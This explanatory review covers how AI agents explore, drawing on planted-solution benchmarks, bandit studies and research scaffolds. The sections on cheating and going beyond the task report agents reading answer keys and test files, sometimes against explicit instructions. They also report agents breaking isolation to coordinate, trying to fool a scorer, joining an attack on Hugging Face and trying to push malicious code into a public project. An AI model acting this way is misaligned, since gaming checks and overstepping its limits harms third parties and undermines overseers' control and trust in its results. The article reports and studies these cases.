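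### From "be curious" to "investigate every file"

Engländer and colleagues also tested four weaker prompts on Terminal-Bench with the same model. The base prompt describes the tools and tells the agent to get the task done, and the others add to it:

| Prompt | Interaction per run, solution planted | Success per run, solution planted | Success per run, original benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base prompt | 23.1% | 48.5% | 40.0% |
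| + explore the environment first | 29.3% | 52.5% | 41.4% |
| + explore, be curious | 30.1% | 52.6% | 42.4% |
| + explore, reflect after each step | 30.6% | 53.4% | 42.9% |
| + explore, investigate every file | 37.1% | 55.9% | 44.5% |

Under the base prompt, which best shows what the agent does unasked, the agent touched the solution in a little under a quarter of runs. Asking it to explore first added about six percentage points. Some of this rise may come from agents seeing the file more often, but the researchers don't report discovery separately for each prompt.

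Telling the agent to be curious, and not to assume that the instructions outlined the best approach, added only seven more runs out of 800 (80 tasks with ten attempts at each). The order to investigate every file added 63 runs to the plain exploration prompt's total. The model seems to follow instructions to take a specific action much more easily than instructions to adopt a character trait.

The result for reflection is harder to interpret because that prompt, as printed, also tells the agent to investigate every file. If the researchers ran the printed version, also asking the agent to reflect on each result made it less likely to open the solution, with interaction falling from 37.1% to 30.6%.

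Engländer and colleagues emphasise that the prompt that led to the most interaction also gave the best results on the original benchmark, which contains no planted solutions. This suggests that looking around helps with ordinary work. A simpler instruction to explore also raised success on all three original benchmarks, by 1.4 points on Terminal-Bench, 1.9 on AppWorld and 4.4 on SWE-Bench. But these gains are modest and come from one model, and the prompts rank differently when the agent gets ten attempts. It then solved the most original Terminal-Bench tasks with the reflection prompt (71.3%), compared with 67.5% when told to investigate every file.

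### More reasoning and fewer tools

GPT-OSS-120B has three settings for how much it reasons before it acts. On Terminal-Bench, the share of runs in which the agent interacted with the solution rose from 11.1% at the low setting to 27.9% at medium and 37.1% at high. The share in which it saw the solution rose less, from 63.0% to 81.2%. Among runs in which it saw the solution, the share that interacted with it rose from about 18% to 46%, so most of the increase came from what the agent did after seeing the solution. On SWE-Bench, interaction rose from 0.8% to 17.4%, while on AppWorld it stayed at or near zero at every setting.

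More reasoning doesn't always make agents notice more. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families in 1,920 trials, some of which included a faulty tool. The reasoning models noticed the faults less often, although they acted more. This doesn't contradict the result from Engländer and colleagues, who changed a setting on one model rather than comparing separately trained models.

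Adding a tool had the opposite effect. In the SWE-Bench runs, Engländer and colleagues gave some agents only a command line and others a dedicated file editor as well. They tested GPT-OSS-120B and a Command A model fine-tuned on software repairs, each in two scaffolds called Terminus and SWE-agent. All the runs in this table had a planted solution:

| Model and scaffold | Interaction without editor | Interaction with editor | Success without editor | Success with editor |
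|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, Terminus | 17.4% | 11.3% | 46.9% | 50.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, SWE-agent | 16.0% | 8.4% | 12.0% | 48.6% |
| Command A, Terminus | 21.5% | 19.0% | 42.7% | 44.6% |
| Command A, SWE-agent | 11.1% | 5.4% | 25.2% | 35.2% |

Engländer and colleagues' claim that removing the editor roughly doubles interaction holds only in SWE-agent. In Terminus, removing it increased interaction by about half for GPT-OSS-120B and by much less for Command A.

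The researchers suggest that an agent with an editor starts editing out of habit instead of examining its environment. The timing fits this reasonably well. Agents that touched the solution first did so at around step 18 with the editor and step 15 without it, so the editor seems to stop some agents from looking rather than delay them. The Command A model had never seen this editor during the researchers' fine-tuning, so any such habit must have come from earlier training.

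The editor reduced interaction and raised success in all four comparisons. More curiosity therefore doesn't always mean better performance, although the researchers claim more generally that the two go together.

### What training data does

To study the effect of training, Engländer and colleagues fine-tuned Command A Reasoning on three sets of trajectories generated by GPT-OSS-120B. The first set covered a broad range of command-line tasks, the second only AppWorld's training tasks, and the third software repairs.

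On AppWorld, the model trained on AppWorld interacted with the planted solution in 3.7% of runs, and the broadly trained model did so in 6.3%. Over ten attempts, the AppWorld model interacted with it at least once on 26.9% of tasks, and the broadly trained model on 41.5%. Without planted solutions, the AppWorld model succeeded more often per attempt (43.8% against 34.7%), but with ten attempts the broadly trained model solved slightly more tasks (64.3% against 62.0%). The researchers conclude that narrow training makes a model try fewer different approaches. An effect in that direction is plausible, but the ten-attempt difference in tasks solved is small, and the two models' results overlapped across the three random seeds used to train each.

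Training on the same kind of task as the test didn't always reduce curiosity. On SWE-Bench, the model trained on software repairs interacted with the solution in 21.5% of runs, compared with 14.8% for the broadly trained model. Engländer and colleagues therefore blame the narrowness of the AppWorld data rather than its similarity to the test. They treat AppWorld as a narrow part of what Terminal-Bench covers, but only four of Terminal-Bench's 80 tasks closely resemble it. The cause could just as well be that AppWorld teaches a very efficient routine for finding and calling app commands, which leaves the model little reason to look at anything else.

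The comparison also includes only fine-tuned models, not the model before fine-tuning. It shows that one set of examples left a model less curious than another set did, but not whether fine-tuning made the original model less curious.

The way the researchers selected training examples may also matter. For each training task they generated five attempts and kept only the shortest successful one, which tends to remove runs with detours. They did this for all three models, so it can't explain the differences between them. It could have kept interaction low in all three, although on Terminal-Bench and AppWorld the broadly trained model interacted more than GPT-OSS-120B, whose runs it had learned from.

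Engländer and colleagues think the deeper problem is that the training examples come from agents whose plans worked. Nothing in the environment contradicts these agents' expectations, so a model trained on the examples learns to look for particular information and act on it, but gets no practice reacting to things it wasn't looking for. The researchers tried to correct this with three kinds of training data, none of which increased interaction: examples chosen for curious first steps, examples in which files disappeared and came back partway through, and examples that forced the agent to recover from bad steps.

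### Did the agents suspect a trap?

Suspecting a trap would be a good reason for an agent to leave a file called `solution.sh` alone, but Engländer and colleagues found no evidence that agents did so for this reason. They took the runs in which GPT-OSS-120B or GLM-4.7 saw the solution but didn't interact with it, and had GLM-4.7 sort them into five categories based on the agent's reasoning and actions in the three steps after it saw the solution. GLM-4.7 did not find a run on any benchmark in which the agent had rejected the solution as a possible trap.

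On SWE-Bench, the agents' reasoning didn't mention the solution in over 96% of these runs. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-OSS-120B didn't mention it in 50.0% of such runs, mentioned it without planning to use it in 44.6%, and said it preferred its own approach in 4.9%. The paper's general claim that these agents proceed as if they had never seen the solution is therefore too strong for Terminal-Bench, where GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged it about half the time.

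The researchers checked 50 of the classifications by hand and found the supporting evidence correct. Still, the method can only detect reasons that an agent writes down. The UK AI Security Institute reported in July 2026 that models that cheated in its cybersecurity tests often didn't reason about it in writing. A model could similarly leave a file alone without explaining why. However, agents were more willing to open the file at higher reasoning effort, which is some evidence against hidden suspicion, since more thought would probably not have that effect on a wary agent.

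A newer model has shown similar inattention to harmful changes in its inputs. *AgentPerturb* (2026) examined 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a task after researchers altered its instructions, context or tool results. The model succeeded at the same tasks without the alterations. In 27 of the 30 runs, it never remarked that anything might be wrong. Since the sample contains only failures, we can't use it to estimate how often the model would notice such alterations.

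#### Could they have used it?

The agents could also have ignored the solutions because they weren't able to use them. Engländer and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-OSS-120B increasing amounts of help on Terminal-Bench:

- With no extra help, it interacted with the solution in 37.1% of runs and succeeded in 55.9%.
- When it first saw the file, a message asked whether anything it had observed could be relevant. Interaction rose to 53.3% and success to 60.0%.
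- With the solution written into its first thought, it succeeded in 61.7% of runs.
- With the solution in the task prompt, it succeeded in 76.3%.
- When told to find the solution file and run it, it interacted in 95.0% of runs and succeeded in 81.7%.

The model could clearly use most of the solutions. The question about relevance is the most interesting of these changes because it didn't mention the file. But the researchers could choose when to ask it only because they knew where the solution was. In ordinary use, a scaffold would have to insert the question after every step or predict when to insert it. An instruction to run the file also gives the agent permission to run it, so the jump to 95.0% may partly reflect that permission.

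#### Names, randomness and harder puzzles

The file's name made little difference. On Terminal-Bench, GPT-OSS-120B interacted with the solution in 37.5% of runs when the file was called `README.md`, almost the same as for `solution.sh`. On SWE-Bench, the rate was 8.6% for `SOLUTION.md` and 7.0% for a name that described the file as the solution to this specific task and included an instruction to read it first. Changing the temperature between 0 and 1 had a negligible effect.

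Splitting the solution across two files didn't change interaction either, but encrypting it and leaving a hint about how to decrypt it reduced interaction to 19.6%. Success fell to 37.9%, below the 44.5% on the original benchmark, which had no solution to find. Perhaps some agents spent their effort on the puzzle instead of the task. If so, investigating can lower an agent's success, and ignoring some of what it sees isn't always a mistake.

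### Is using a planted answer curiosity or cheating?

An agent that finds the answers to a test and copies them has noticed something useful in its surroundings, but few people would praise that as curiosity. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, calls it "solution contamination" when a model accesses information that improperly reveals the answer to a test, and counts it as a kind of cheating.

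Four months after Engländer and colleagues' study, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni ran a very similar experiment to measure cheating (*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, 2026). They added a folder called `admin`, containing the solution, the tests and a README, to the 89 tasks of a newer version of Terminal-Bench. They describe the README as meant to tell agents to keep out, but the text they print only explains what the files are for. They counted any access to the solution or the tests as reward hacking.

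Five recent agents did each task once with no warning and once with each of four warnings. With no warning, GPT-5.6 Sol accessed the files in 34.5% of runs, GLM-5.2 in 44.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 47.7%. These rates are in the same range as those on the older Terminal-Bench, even though nobody had told these agents to investigate every file. Roth and colleagues didn't measure how many agents saw the folder and left it alone, so the gap between discovery and interaction can't be calculated.

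A general warning to avoid unintended ways of solving the task cut the access rate to 15.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 25.0% for GLM-5.2. When the prompt told agents not to access solution or test files, GPT-5.6 Sol stopped accessing them completely. So whether an agent uses a solution depends partly on whether it treats this as allowed. Gemini, however, accessed the files more often after the general warning (59.8%), and still did so in 16.3% of runs when told not to read the folder.

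This makes the interaction rate hard to interpret on its own. A low rate could mean that the agent didn't notice the solution or that it noticed and chose not to use it, while a high rate could come from an attentive agent or from one that will take any shortcut. For the models that Engländer and colleagues tested, inattention better explains the low rates, because their written reasoning so rarely includes deciding not to use the solution, and a well-timed question about relevance raised the rate. For a newer model, a low rate might instead be a sign of good behaviour.

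It would help to separate investigating a file from using it. In one run of the newer experiment, Claude Opus 5 read the test file, built a program to match it, said so in its final report and offered to redo the work without the file. An agent could instead open the file, recognise it as an answer key, tell the user and solve the task independently. Both runs would count equally towards the interaction rate.

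A cleaner test would include information that the agent clearly should use, such as a note that the requirements have changed. An agent that ignored the note would be at fault, and reading it would not be cheating.

### When agents go far beyond the task

In July 2026, some agents investigated much more than their developers wanted. OpenAI was testing agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

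METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, attributes about 95% of the agents involved to an unreleased OpenAI research model and about 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked the agents to look for each other, but some noticed traces of other agents on a system they shared, realised that this could help them, and investigated. One of them wrote in its reasoning, "OH MY GOD! There is a shared message board". Their behaviour fits the definition of environmental curiosity almost exactly.

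The assigned task drove this behaviour. The benchmark's designers estimate that about 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the specified weakness. According to METR, agents with impossible tasks usually started the search for a way to cheat the automated scorer, and agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined partly because they thought it would help the group. One researcher pointed out that their training had included cooperating with other agents.

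The agents' extensive research also left them with a false belief about their environment. They had read the benchmark's paper and concluded that the scorer would check their records for cheating. OpenAI hadn't set up such a check, but the agents spent much of their effort trying to get past it.

METR's staff had six days on OpenAI's premises and had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, which made errors. The data also came only from agents that had used the message board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI launched. METR's account therefore describes in detail what those agents did, but it is a poor basis for estimating how often an agent would start such a search.

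AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) gives a rough estimate of how often agents take unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. AISI ran seven models on a cybersecurity challenge with open internet access, and in ten of the 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 such actions. The most serious was an attempt to get malicious code into a public software project, which a human reviewer stopped. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

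Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. The actions occurred in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs (21%), one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3%) and none of the 44 runs with the other five models. But the actions weren't independent. Most came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and used things an earlier one had left online.

AISI says its setup made this behaviour more likely. It had switched off the developers' cyber safety filters and hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, an error in the prompt led the agent to believe no solution existed within the rules. But some agents went beyond their task even when they had everything they needed to solve it properly. AISI can't yet say how far the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

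### Why some agents ignore the answer and others go looking

Part of the explanation is that Engländer and colleagues used models from 2025, while the unreleased OpenAI model and Mythos 5 are newer and much more capable. But a newer model won't necessarily investigate everything around it. AISI gave all seven models the same kind of challenge and found nothing of this sort in five of them. And when Roth and colleagues put the answers in a folder, GPT-5.6 Sol left them alone in about two thirds of its runs.

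The agents also had different reasons to look around. Most of the tasks with planted solutions have a familiar procedure, such as finding the faulty code and editing it. While this seems to be working, an agent has little reason to examine a stray file. An agent with an impossible task eventually runs out of familiar procedures, and anything unusual in its environment then becomes a possible way forward.

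The timing of the agents' actions suggests that exploring at the start of a task and searching when stuck are two separate processes. In Engländer and colleagues' editor experiment, agents that accessed the solution typically did so in the first quarter of the run. In Roth and colleagues' runs with a general warning, half of the first accesses also came in the first quarter. These agents were mostly looking around before they started work. The Hugging Face attack, by contrast, began days after the first agents had started and grew out of long efforts to get past an obstacle. A test with planted solutions mainly measures whether an agent notices something in passing, so a low score is weak evidence of how hard the same agent would search if it got stuck.

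Roth and colleagues found that models opened the folder more often on harder tasks, which fits the idea that difficulty encourages searching. But they measured difficulty by how long the models took, and an agent that spends more time in an environment also has more chances to open the folder.

Scale matters too, because a behaviour that is rare in each run becomes very likely somewhere among many runs. GPT-OSS-120B used the solution command in only about 0.5% of its AppWorld runs. If 1,000 independent runs each had that chance, the probability that at least one would use it is

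1 − 0.995^1000 ≈ 0.99

In Engländer and colleagues' experiment, anything an agent found by chance would have been lost when its run ended, but an agent on the message board could tell hundreds of others what it had found. METR found that over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in. GPT-OSS-120B interacted with the solution in 95.0% of runs once its prompt pointed to the file. The models and situations are very different, but in both cases most agents acted on something once they were told about it, even if few would have noticed it themselves.

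## How agents choose between familiar and untried options

Once an agent has a task, it has to choose between exploiting a familiar approach and exploring an untried one. Researchers study a simplified form of this trade-off called the multi-armed bandit, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine.

In a bandit problem, the agent has K options and picks one per round for T rounds. Each option succeeds with a probability the agent doesn't know, and the agent sees only the result of the option it picked. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions Between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (Chen, Lv and Xie, 2026) lists online advertising among the practical uses. To learn which advert gets the most clicks, a website has to keep showing adverts, including some that turn out to be bad.

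The usual measure of performance is regret, the expected number of successes the agent loses by not always picking the best option:

regret = T · μ* − Σ μ(a_t)

Here μ* is the success probability of the best option, and μ(a_t) is the success probability of the option picked in round t. If the best option succeeds 60% of the time and the agent spends 100 rounds picking one that succeeds 40% of the time, its regret is 100 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 20 successes.

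### Greedy choice and two alternatives

A greedy chooser tries each option once and then always picks the one with the highest average reward so far. It can get permanently stuck on a worse option.

Say option A succeeds with probability 0.6 and option B with probability 0.4. On the first try of each, A fails with probability 0.4 and B succeeds with probability 0.4, so the chance of both is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If both happen, A's average is 0 and B's is 1. B's average can fall later, but it can't reach 0 because it always includes that first success, so the greedy chooser never goes back to A.

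The full risk is higher than 16% because both options can also fail on the first try, which happens with probability 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. If the chooser then breaks ties at random, it will stick with whichever option succeeds first, which is B 40% of the time. This adds 0.24 × 0.4 ≈ 0.10, so the greedy chooser gets stuck on the worse option in at least a quarter of runs.

The upper-confidence-bound method (UCB) avoids this by adding a bonus for options it has rarely tried:

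score = average so far + √(C / n)

n is the number of times the chooser has tried the option, and C sets the size of the bonus. With C = 1, the unlucky start gives A a score of 0 + 1 = 1 and B a score of 1 + 1 = 2, so the chooser picks B. If B then fails twice, its average drops to 1/3 and its bonus to about 0.58. Its score of 0.91 is now lower than A's, so the chooser returns to A. A greedy chooser would stay with B, since 1/3 is still more than 0.

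Thompson sampling uses randomness instead of a bonus. For each option, the chooser keeps a probability distribution over its possible success rates. Each round, it draws one rate at random from each distribution and picks the option with the highest draw. If every rate seemed equally likely at first, the chooser has a 1/6 chance of trying A after the unlucky start, and this chance grows when B fails.

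The expected regret of greedy choice grows in proportion to T because some greedy runs stay stuck forever. The expected regret of UCB and Thompson sampling grows no faster than roughly √(K · T · log T), so their average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

### GPT-4 and the five buttons

In *Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?*, Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues (2024) gave language models a bandit problem with five buttons. One button succeeded 60% of the time and the other four 40%. Most runs lasted 100 rounds, and the model could learn only from the history in its prompt.

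The prompts combined five yes-or-no choices, which gives 2^5 = 32 designs:

- whether the story was about showing adverts instead of pressing buttons
- whether the prompt hinted at the need to balance exploration and exploitation
- whether it summarised the history as the number of tries and average reward for each button, instead of listing every round
- whether the model answered with a probability for each button instead of naming one
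- whether the model reasoned in writing before answering

Krishnamurthy and colleagues tested the June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, and varied the temperature. GPT-4 was expensive, so their main experiment with it covered only ten combinations of prompt and settings, with ten runs each.

Total reward over 100 rounds is a poor measure because it depends too much on luck. GPT-4 with the most basic prompt had a higher median reward than UCB or Thompson sampling, even though in half its runs it never picked the best button in the last 50 rounds. Krishnamurthy and colleagues therefore counted such runs, which they called suffix failures. They also checked for the opposite problem, a model that keeps trying everything, by taking the share of rounds spent on the least-used button and multiplying it by five, so that the result is 1 if the model uses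 all the buttons equally.

| Chooser | Suffix failures | Evenness of choices | Rounds with a greedy choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 2% | 0.18 | 76% |
| Thompson sampling | 1% | 0.28 | 62% |
| Greedy | 48% | 0.05 | 100% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% | 0.03 | 52% |
| + hint to explore | 70% | 0.05 | 59% |
| + summarised history | 60% | 0.07 | 99% |
| + written reasoning | 50% | 0.09 | 78% |
| + answer as probabilities | 0% | 0.41 | 45% |
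| + hint, summary and reasoning | 30% | 0.09 | 93% |
| + hint, summary, reasoning and a reminder to reason | 0% | 0.33 | 69% |

Only the last configuration explored satisfactorily. Asking for probabilities also prevented suffix failures, but GPT-4 then kept spreading its choices over all five buttons instead of settling on the best one. No configuration of GPT-3.5 or Llama 2 succeeded.

No single change to the prompt solved the problem in the five-button game. With ten runs per row, the difference between 50% and 70% is only two runs, so we shouldn't conclude that the hint did harm, but there's no sign that it helped by itself either. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) found that GPT-4 settled early on a worse option more often when the prompt only implied a need to explore than when it asked for exploration directly, so a hint may well help.

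### Why a summary of the history helps

After 100 rounds, a model with the raw history has to go through a list of 100 results and count the tries and successes for each of five buttons. The summary gives it those ten numbers. It also shows how rarely the model has tried some buttons, which UCB uses to calculate its bonus.

However, a summary also makes greedy choice easier. With the summary alone, GPT-4 picked the button with the best average in 99% of rounds. It apparently read the averages correctly and ignored the counts. Adding the hint and the reasoning may have led it to use both.

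The direct evidence that the summary helps is weaker than the paper's conclusion suggests. In a longer test with 200 rounds and 40 runs, the successful configuration had suffix failures in 3% of runs (about one), and the same configuration with a raw history had them in 12% (about five). If the summary made no difference, a gap at least this large in either direction would occur about 20% of the time. Some support comes from another group's experiments, which Krishnamurthy and colleagues describe. GPT-4 and GPT-4o explored the five buttons well when the researchers reweighted the rewards in the history, and failed when they didn't.

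### What changed with reasoning models

Newer models have largely solved the counting problem. Harris and Slivkins (2025), in *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, showed models the complete raw history for five options and asked which had the best average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often got it wrong, and did worse with longer histories. GPT-5-mini, added in a later revision, was right every time.

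So a current model probably doesn't need a summary to work out which button looks best. That ability is enough for greedy choice, but the test doesn't show whether GPT-5-mini would ever press a button that looks worse to learn more about it.

#### Two options, then four that change

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, compared how people, three ordinary models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) and three reasoning models (o3-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1) played complete games. The people and the models were all told to maximise their total reward.

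They separated two kinds of exploration by fitting a formula to the choices:

P(pick option k) ∝ exp{β · [Q_k + φ · S_k + ρ · R_k]}

Q_k is the estimated reward of option k, S_k is the uncertainty of that estimate, and R_k is 1 if the player picked k in the previous round and 0 otherwise. A low β means more random choices. A positive φ means that the player favours options it knows less about, which Zhang and colleagues call directed exploration. Its effect is much like that of UCB's bonus. ρ measures the player's tendency to repeat its last choice.

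In the first game, players chose between two options with fixed average rewards over ten rounds. The ordinary models chose more randomly than people and showed little directed exploration. Reasoning increased directed exploration, and o3-mini on its high setting showed more of it than people did.

But this game doesn't require much exploration. The difference between the two options is usually large compared with the noise. With the values Zhang and colleagues used, trying each option once identifies the better one about 90% of the time. Krishnamurthy and colleagues made a similar point about the easier version of their button game, where GPT-4 did well by behaving almost greedily.

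The second game had four options whose average rewards drifted over 300 rounds. An option that was poor early on could later become the best, so players had to keep checking the other options. Reasoning made the models' choices less random here too, but the models still showed almost no directed exploration. For Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, φ stayed negative even with written reasoning, meaning they tended to avoid the options with the most uncertain rewards.

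People had the lowest regret in this game. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-R1 came closer to them than UCB or Thompson sampling did, but those two methods are weak baselines here because they assume that the averages don't change. Each model also played only 15 times. The result suggests that a model can get a decent score without exploring the way people do, perhaps because even undirected choices reveal some of the changes in the averages.

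#### What still holds

Newer models still seem to commit too early, at least on harder problems. *Failing to Explore* (2026) tested language models, including GPT-5 models, on search tasks of adjustable difficulty. The models did worse than simple methods that explore first and exploit later. They settled too early on mediocre solutions, and more attempts helped them only a little. *When Greedy Wins* (2025) also describes greedy choice as the default for most models, citing Krishnamurthy and colleagues and a 2025 study by Schmied and colleagues.

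The original result that only one configuration works is much less likely to hold. It came from models released in 2023, and neither Harris and Slivkins nor Zhang and colleagues reran the full five-button game with a reasoning model. GPT-5-mini might succeed with the basic prompt, or it might perfectly identify the button with the best average but then keep pressing it without trying the others.

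Larger models don't always choose better. In *TextBandit* (2025), which gave feedback in words and suppressed the models' reasoning, Qwen3-4B picked the best option 89.2% of the time and the larger Qwen3-8B 37.5%. Qwen3-8B kept trying to reason instead of giving a short answer, so part of the gap may come from how well each model followed the required format.

### When the options are research methods

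A button game lists every option in advance. In *When AI Designs AI*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied a more realistic case, in which agents had to invent methods for six machine learning tasks, including recognising bird species in photographs, classifying emotions in text and forecasting the weather.

To see how widely the agents searched, they first mapped the methods that people had published. Language models summarised 327 entries from papers and code, and split the methods for each task into modules, such as a step that prepares the data or one that combines predictions. Human experts corrected the map. A method's position is its list of choices, one per module, and the distance between two methods is the number of modules in which they differ:

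d(m₁, m₂) = number of modules v where choice_v(m₁) ≠ choice_v(m₂)

If two methods use the same data preparation and the same network but combine their predictions differently, the distance is 1. If they differ only in settings such as the learning rate, the distance is 0. A method that doesn't fit the modules at all counts as outside the map.

Six agents attempted each task twice, once with the human papers and code supplied and once without, for a total of 72 configurations. The agents included Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, Codex with GPT-5.5, and Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each had up to 24 hours on one graphics processor and could submit up to ten solutions, with a score after each.

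The agents stayed close to what people had already done:

- 45.3% of their methods had the same position as a published human method.
- Another 28.4% differed from the nearest human method in one module.
- Only 3.2%, or 23 methods, fell outside the map.

Most of the agents' attempts also repeated an earlier design with different details. The solutions from one configuration occupied a median of only 3.5 different positions, although the agents used nearly all of their ten attempts. Since 23 methods make up 3.2% of the total, there must have been about 720.

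#### Do people search more widely?

Yang and colleagues measured the breadth of search only for agents, so we can't tell from their study whether agents search more or less broadly than people. They built the map from human methods, so every human method in the collection fits on it by design, while an agent's method may not. The 327 entries also come from many research teams, whereas each agent had a day. A fair comparison would give people the same limits of one day and ten attempts, and count how many designs they tried.

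Another test would be to build the map only from older human papers and measure what share of newer ones falls outside it. If that share were also around 3%, recombining known parts would be how most research in these fields works.

Staying close to known methods may also have been sensible, because with only ten attempts, improving a design that already works is often better than starting again. Ten of the 72 configurations matched or beat the best published human result, all by combining the predictions of several models. Eight of those ten were on emotion classification. None of the 23 methods outside the map ranked in the top quarter for its task. However, the best method for weather forecasting differed from the closest human-designed method in three modules, so larger departures sometimes succeeded.

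The scaffold seems to matter a lot for how widely an agent explores. MLEvolve, a specialised research agent, used the same model as Codex, GPT-5.5, but only 16.4% of its methods were within one module of a human method, compared with at least 68% for every other agent, including Codex. Despite this breadth, its average rank was among the worst.

The agents rarely looked for ideas. Five of the six could search the internet, but they searched for existing methods in only two of 60 configurations. When given the human papers and code, they opened only 5.4% of them. They evidently reproduced many human designs from what they had learned in training.

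### From buttons to open-ended work

The bandit results don't transfer directly to an agent working with files, code or research, partly because the agent has to think of its options before it can choose between them. UCB starts by trying every option once, which is easy with five buttons. But a research method with six modules and five choices for each has 5^6 = 15,625 possible designs, and an agent with ten attempts can try less than 0.1% of them. Its performance then depends mostly on which designs it thinks of.

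Language models are fairly good at suggesting options to try. Harris and Slivkins had GPT-4o read a paper's abstract and suggest up to five titles. A standard bandit algorithm then chose among the suggestions for 1,000 rounds, and each choice was rewarded according to its similarity to the real title. For papers on general relativity, five suggestions earned an average reward of 0.68, compared with 0.40 for titles that a standard retrieval method picked from other papers.

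But these are good guesses rather than evidence of a wide search. A single suggestion already earned 0.63, and asking the model for more varied suggestions made no clear difference. (The average also includes rounds spent on the weaker suggestions, so it may understate how good the best of the five was.)

In real work, a model has often read about its options beforehand, as with common programming libraries, whereas it knows nothing about a blue button. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) reports that such prior associations bias how models explore. This bias can help if the familiar option is better, since committing to it early is then not a mistake. It is a problem in an unusual environment, where what the model has read may not apply.

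Feedback works differently too. A good bandit player goes back to a button that failed once, because it may succeed next time. But a script that failed will usually fail again in the same way, which is why Claude's repetition of failed recipes in the potion game was so wasteful. An error message also often explains what went wrong and rules out several other approaches at once, which nothing in the bandit problem does. Some research tasks are closer to the bandit problem, because the score of a machine learning experiment can vary by chance.

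The remedy that worked for GPT-4 is also harder to apply to hours of reading and editing files. Two numbers per option completely describe the history of a button game, but nobody has a similar formula for this kind of work. Models have trouble with even modest complications. Harris and Slivkins tested a puzzle in which the best action depended on the objects in a room. GPT-5.2 and GPT-4o both did worse than a simple linear regression, which chose correctly about 70% of the time even though the true relationship wasn't linear.

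Bandit problems are therefore most informative about an agent that has a clear goal, a few known methods and a score for each attempt, and much less informative about which task an agent will choose when it has no goal. Regret isn't defined for the prompt "Do what you want", because no option is best until somebody decides what counts as success.

Direct tests are a better guide to how agents explore an unfamiliar environment, and they show large differences between models. In the 100-step test by Ye and colleagues, GPT-4.1 averaged 25 to 51 steps, depending on the environment, and found about half of the important places, objects and states. Claude Opus 4.5 used 62 to 98 steps and found about 90%. GPT-4.1's early stopping looks a lot like the premature commitment in the bandit studies, but the newer model mostly avoided it.

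## Prompts and agent designs that widen exploration

An agent that commits too early may do better with the same model in a different scaffold. The designer can rewrite the prompt, keep a record of what the agent has tried, or have the model list several options before it picks one. These changes may make the agent's proposals more varied, lead it to explore more of its environment, or improve its final results. Researchers often measure only one of these effects, and one doesn't guarantee the others.

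### A curriculum written along the way

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Voyager*, built an agent that plays Minecraft, a video game with no set goal. GPT-4 chose every task, using a prompt that contained:

- an overall aim, "to discover as many diverse things as possible"
- the agent's state, such as its inventory, its health and the blocks nearby
- the tasks it had completed and the tasks it had failed
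- rules, including that the next task should be "novel and interesting" but not too hard

GPT-4 reasoned about the agent's progress and then named one task, such as obtaining a wood log. It wrote a program to do the task, and a separate GPT-4 call checked whether the program had worked. After a success, the scaffold saved the program in a library for reuse. After four failed rounds, it added the task to the failed list and moved on. The scaffold kept the lists of completed and failed tasks, so the agent couldn't forget to record a task, as Nachkov and colleagues' agent sometimes did.

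Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as other agents, and travelled 2.3 times as far. The other agents had only a general instruction to explore and get as many items as possible.

To test the curriculum, Wang, Xie and colleagues replaced it with random picks from 101 items that Voyager had obtained. The number of items fell by 93%, which would leave about four of the 63. The drop mostly reflects attempting things in the wrong order, since an agent with an empty inventory has no hope of obtaining a golden sword as its first task. It therefore doesn't show that asking for novelty works. A better test would remove only the request for novelty from the prompt.

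A hand-written curriculum also did worse than GPT-4's, but it was a list of ten steps towards mining a diamond, so it was poorly suited to collecting as many different items as possible.

The number of items the agent obtains also depends on how well it carries out its tasks. The number fell by 73% without the call that checks whether a task succeeded, and it was 5.7 times as high when GPT-4 wrote the programs as when GPT-3.5 did. GPT-4 sometimes proposed impossible tasks, such as crafting a copper sword, which didn't exist in the game, and the agent could discover that they were impossible only by trying and failing.

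### Asking which tasks are interesting

Voyager's prompt specifies that the task should be interesting, but nothing in the scaffold checks whether it is. *OMNI* (2023) adds this check as a separate step. Learning progress can identify tasks that an agent is able to learn, but many of them may be trivial variations, such as walking to one tree and then to the next. OMNI uses a language model to select the learnable tasks that are also interesting.

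*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) removes the fixed list of tasks. A model proposes a new task, and the system represents the task's environment as code. When proposing, the model sees only a few related earlier tasks, because the whole archive wouldn't fit in its context. The system then retrieves the most similar tasks from the archive, and a model judges whether the new one is interesting compared with them. The reasoning is that judging an idea is often easier than producing one. The process resembles how researchers have an idea first and then check the literature.

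This check can still miss duplicates if the retrieval step fails to find an earlier task that was essentially the same. It also relies on the model's judgement of what is interesting, so it could favour tasks that only sound interesting, like GPT-4o's ideas for passing the time in a living room.

### Returning to promising places

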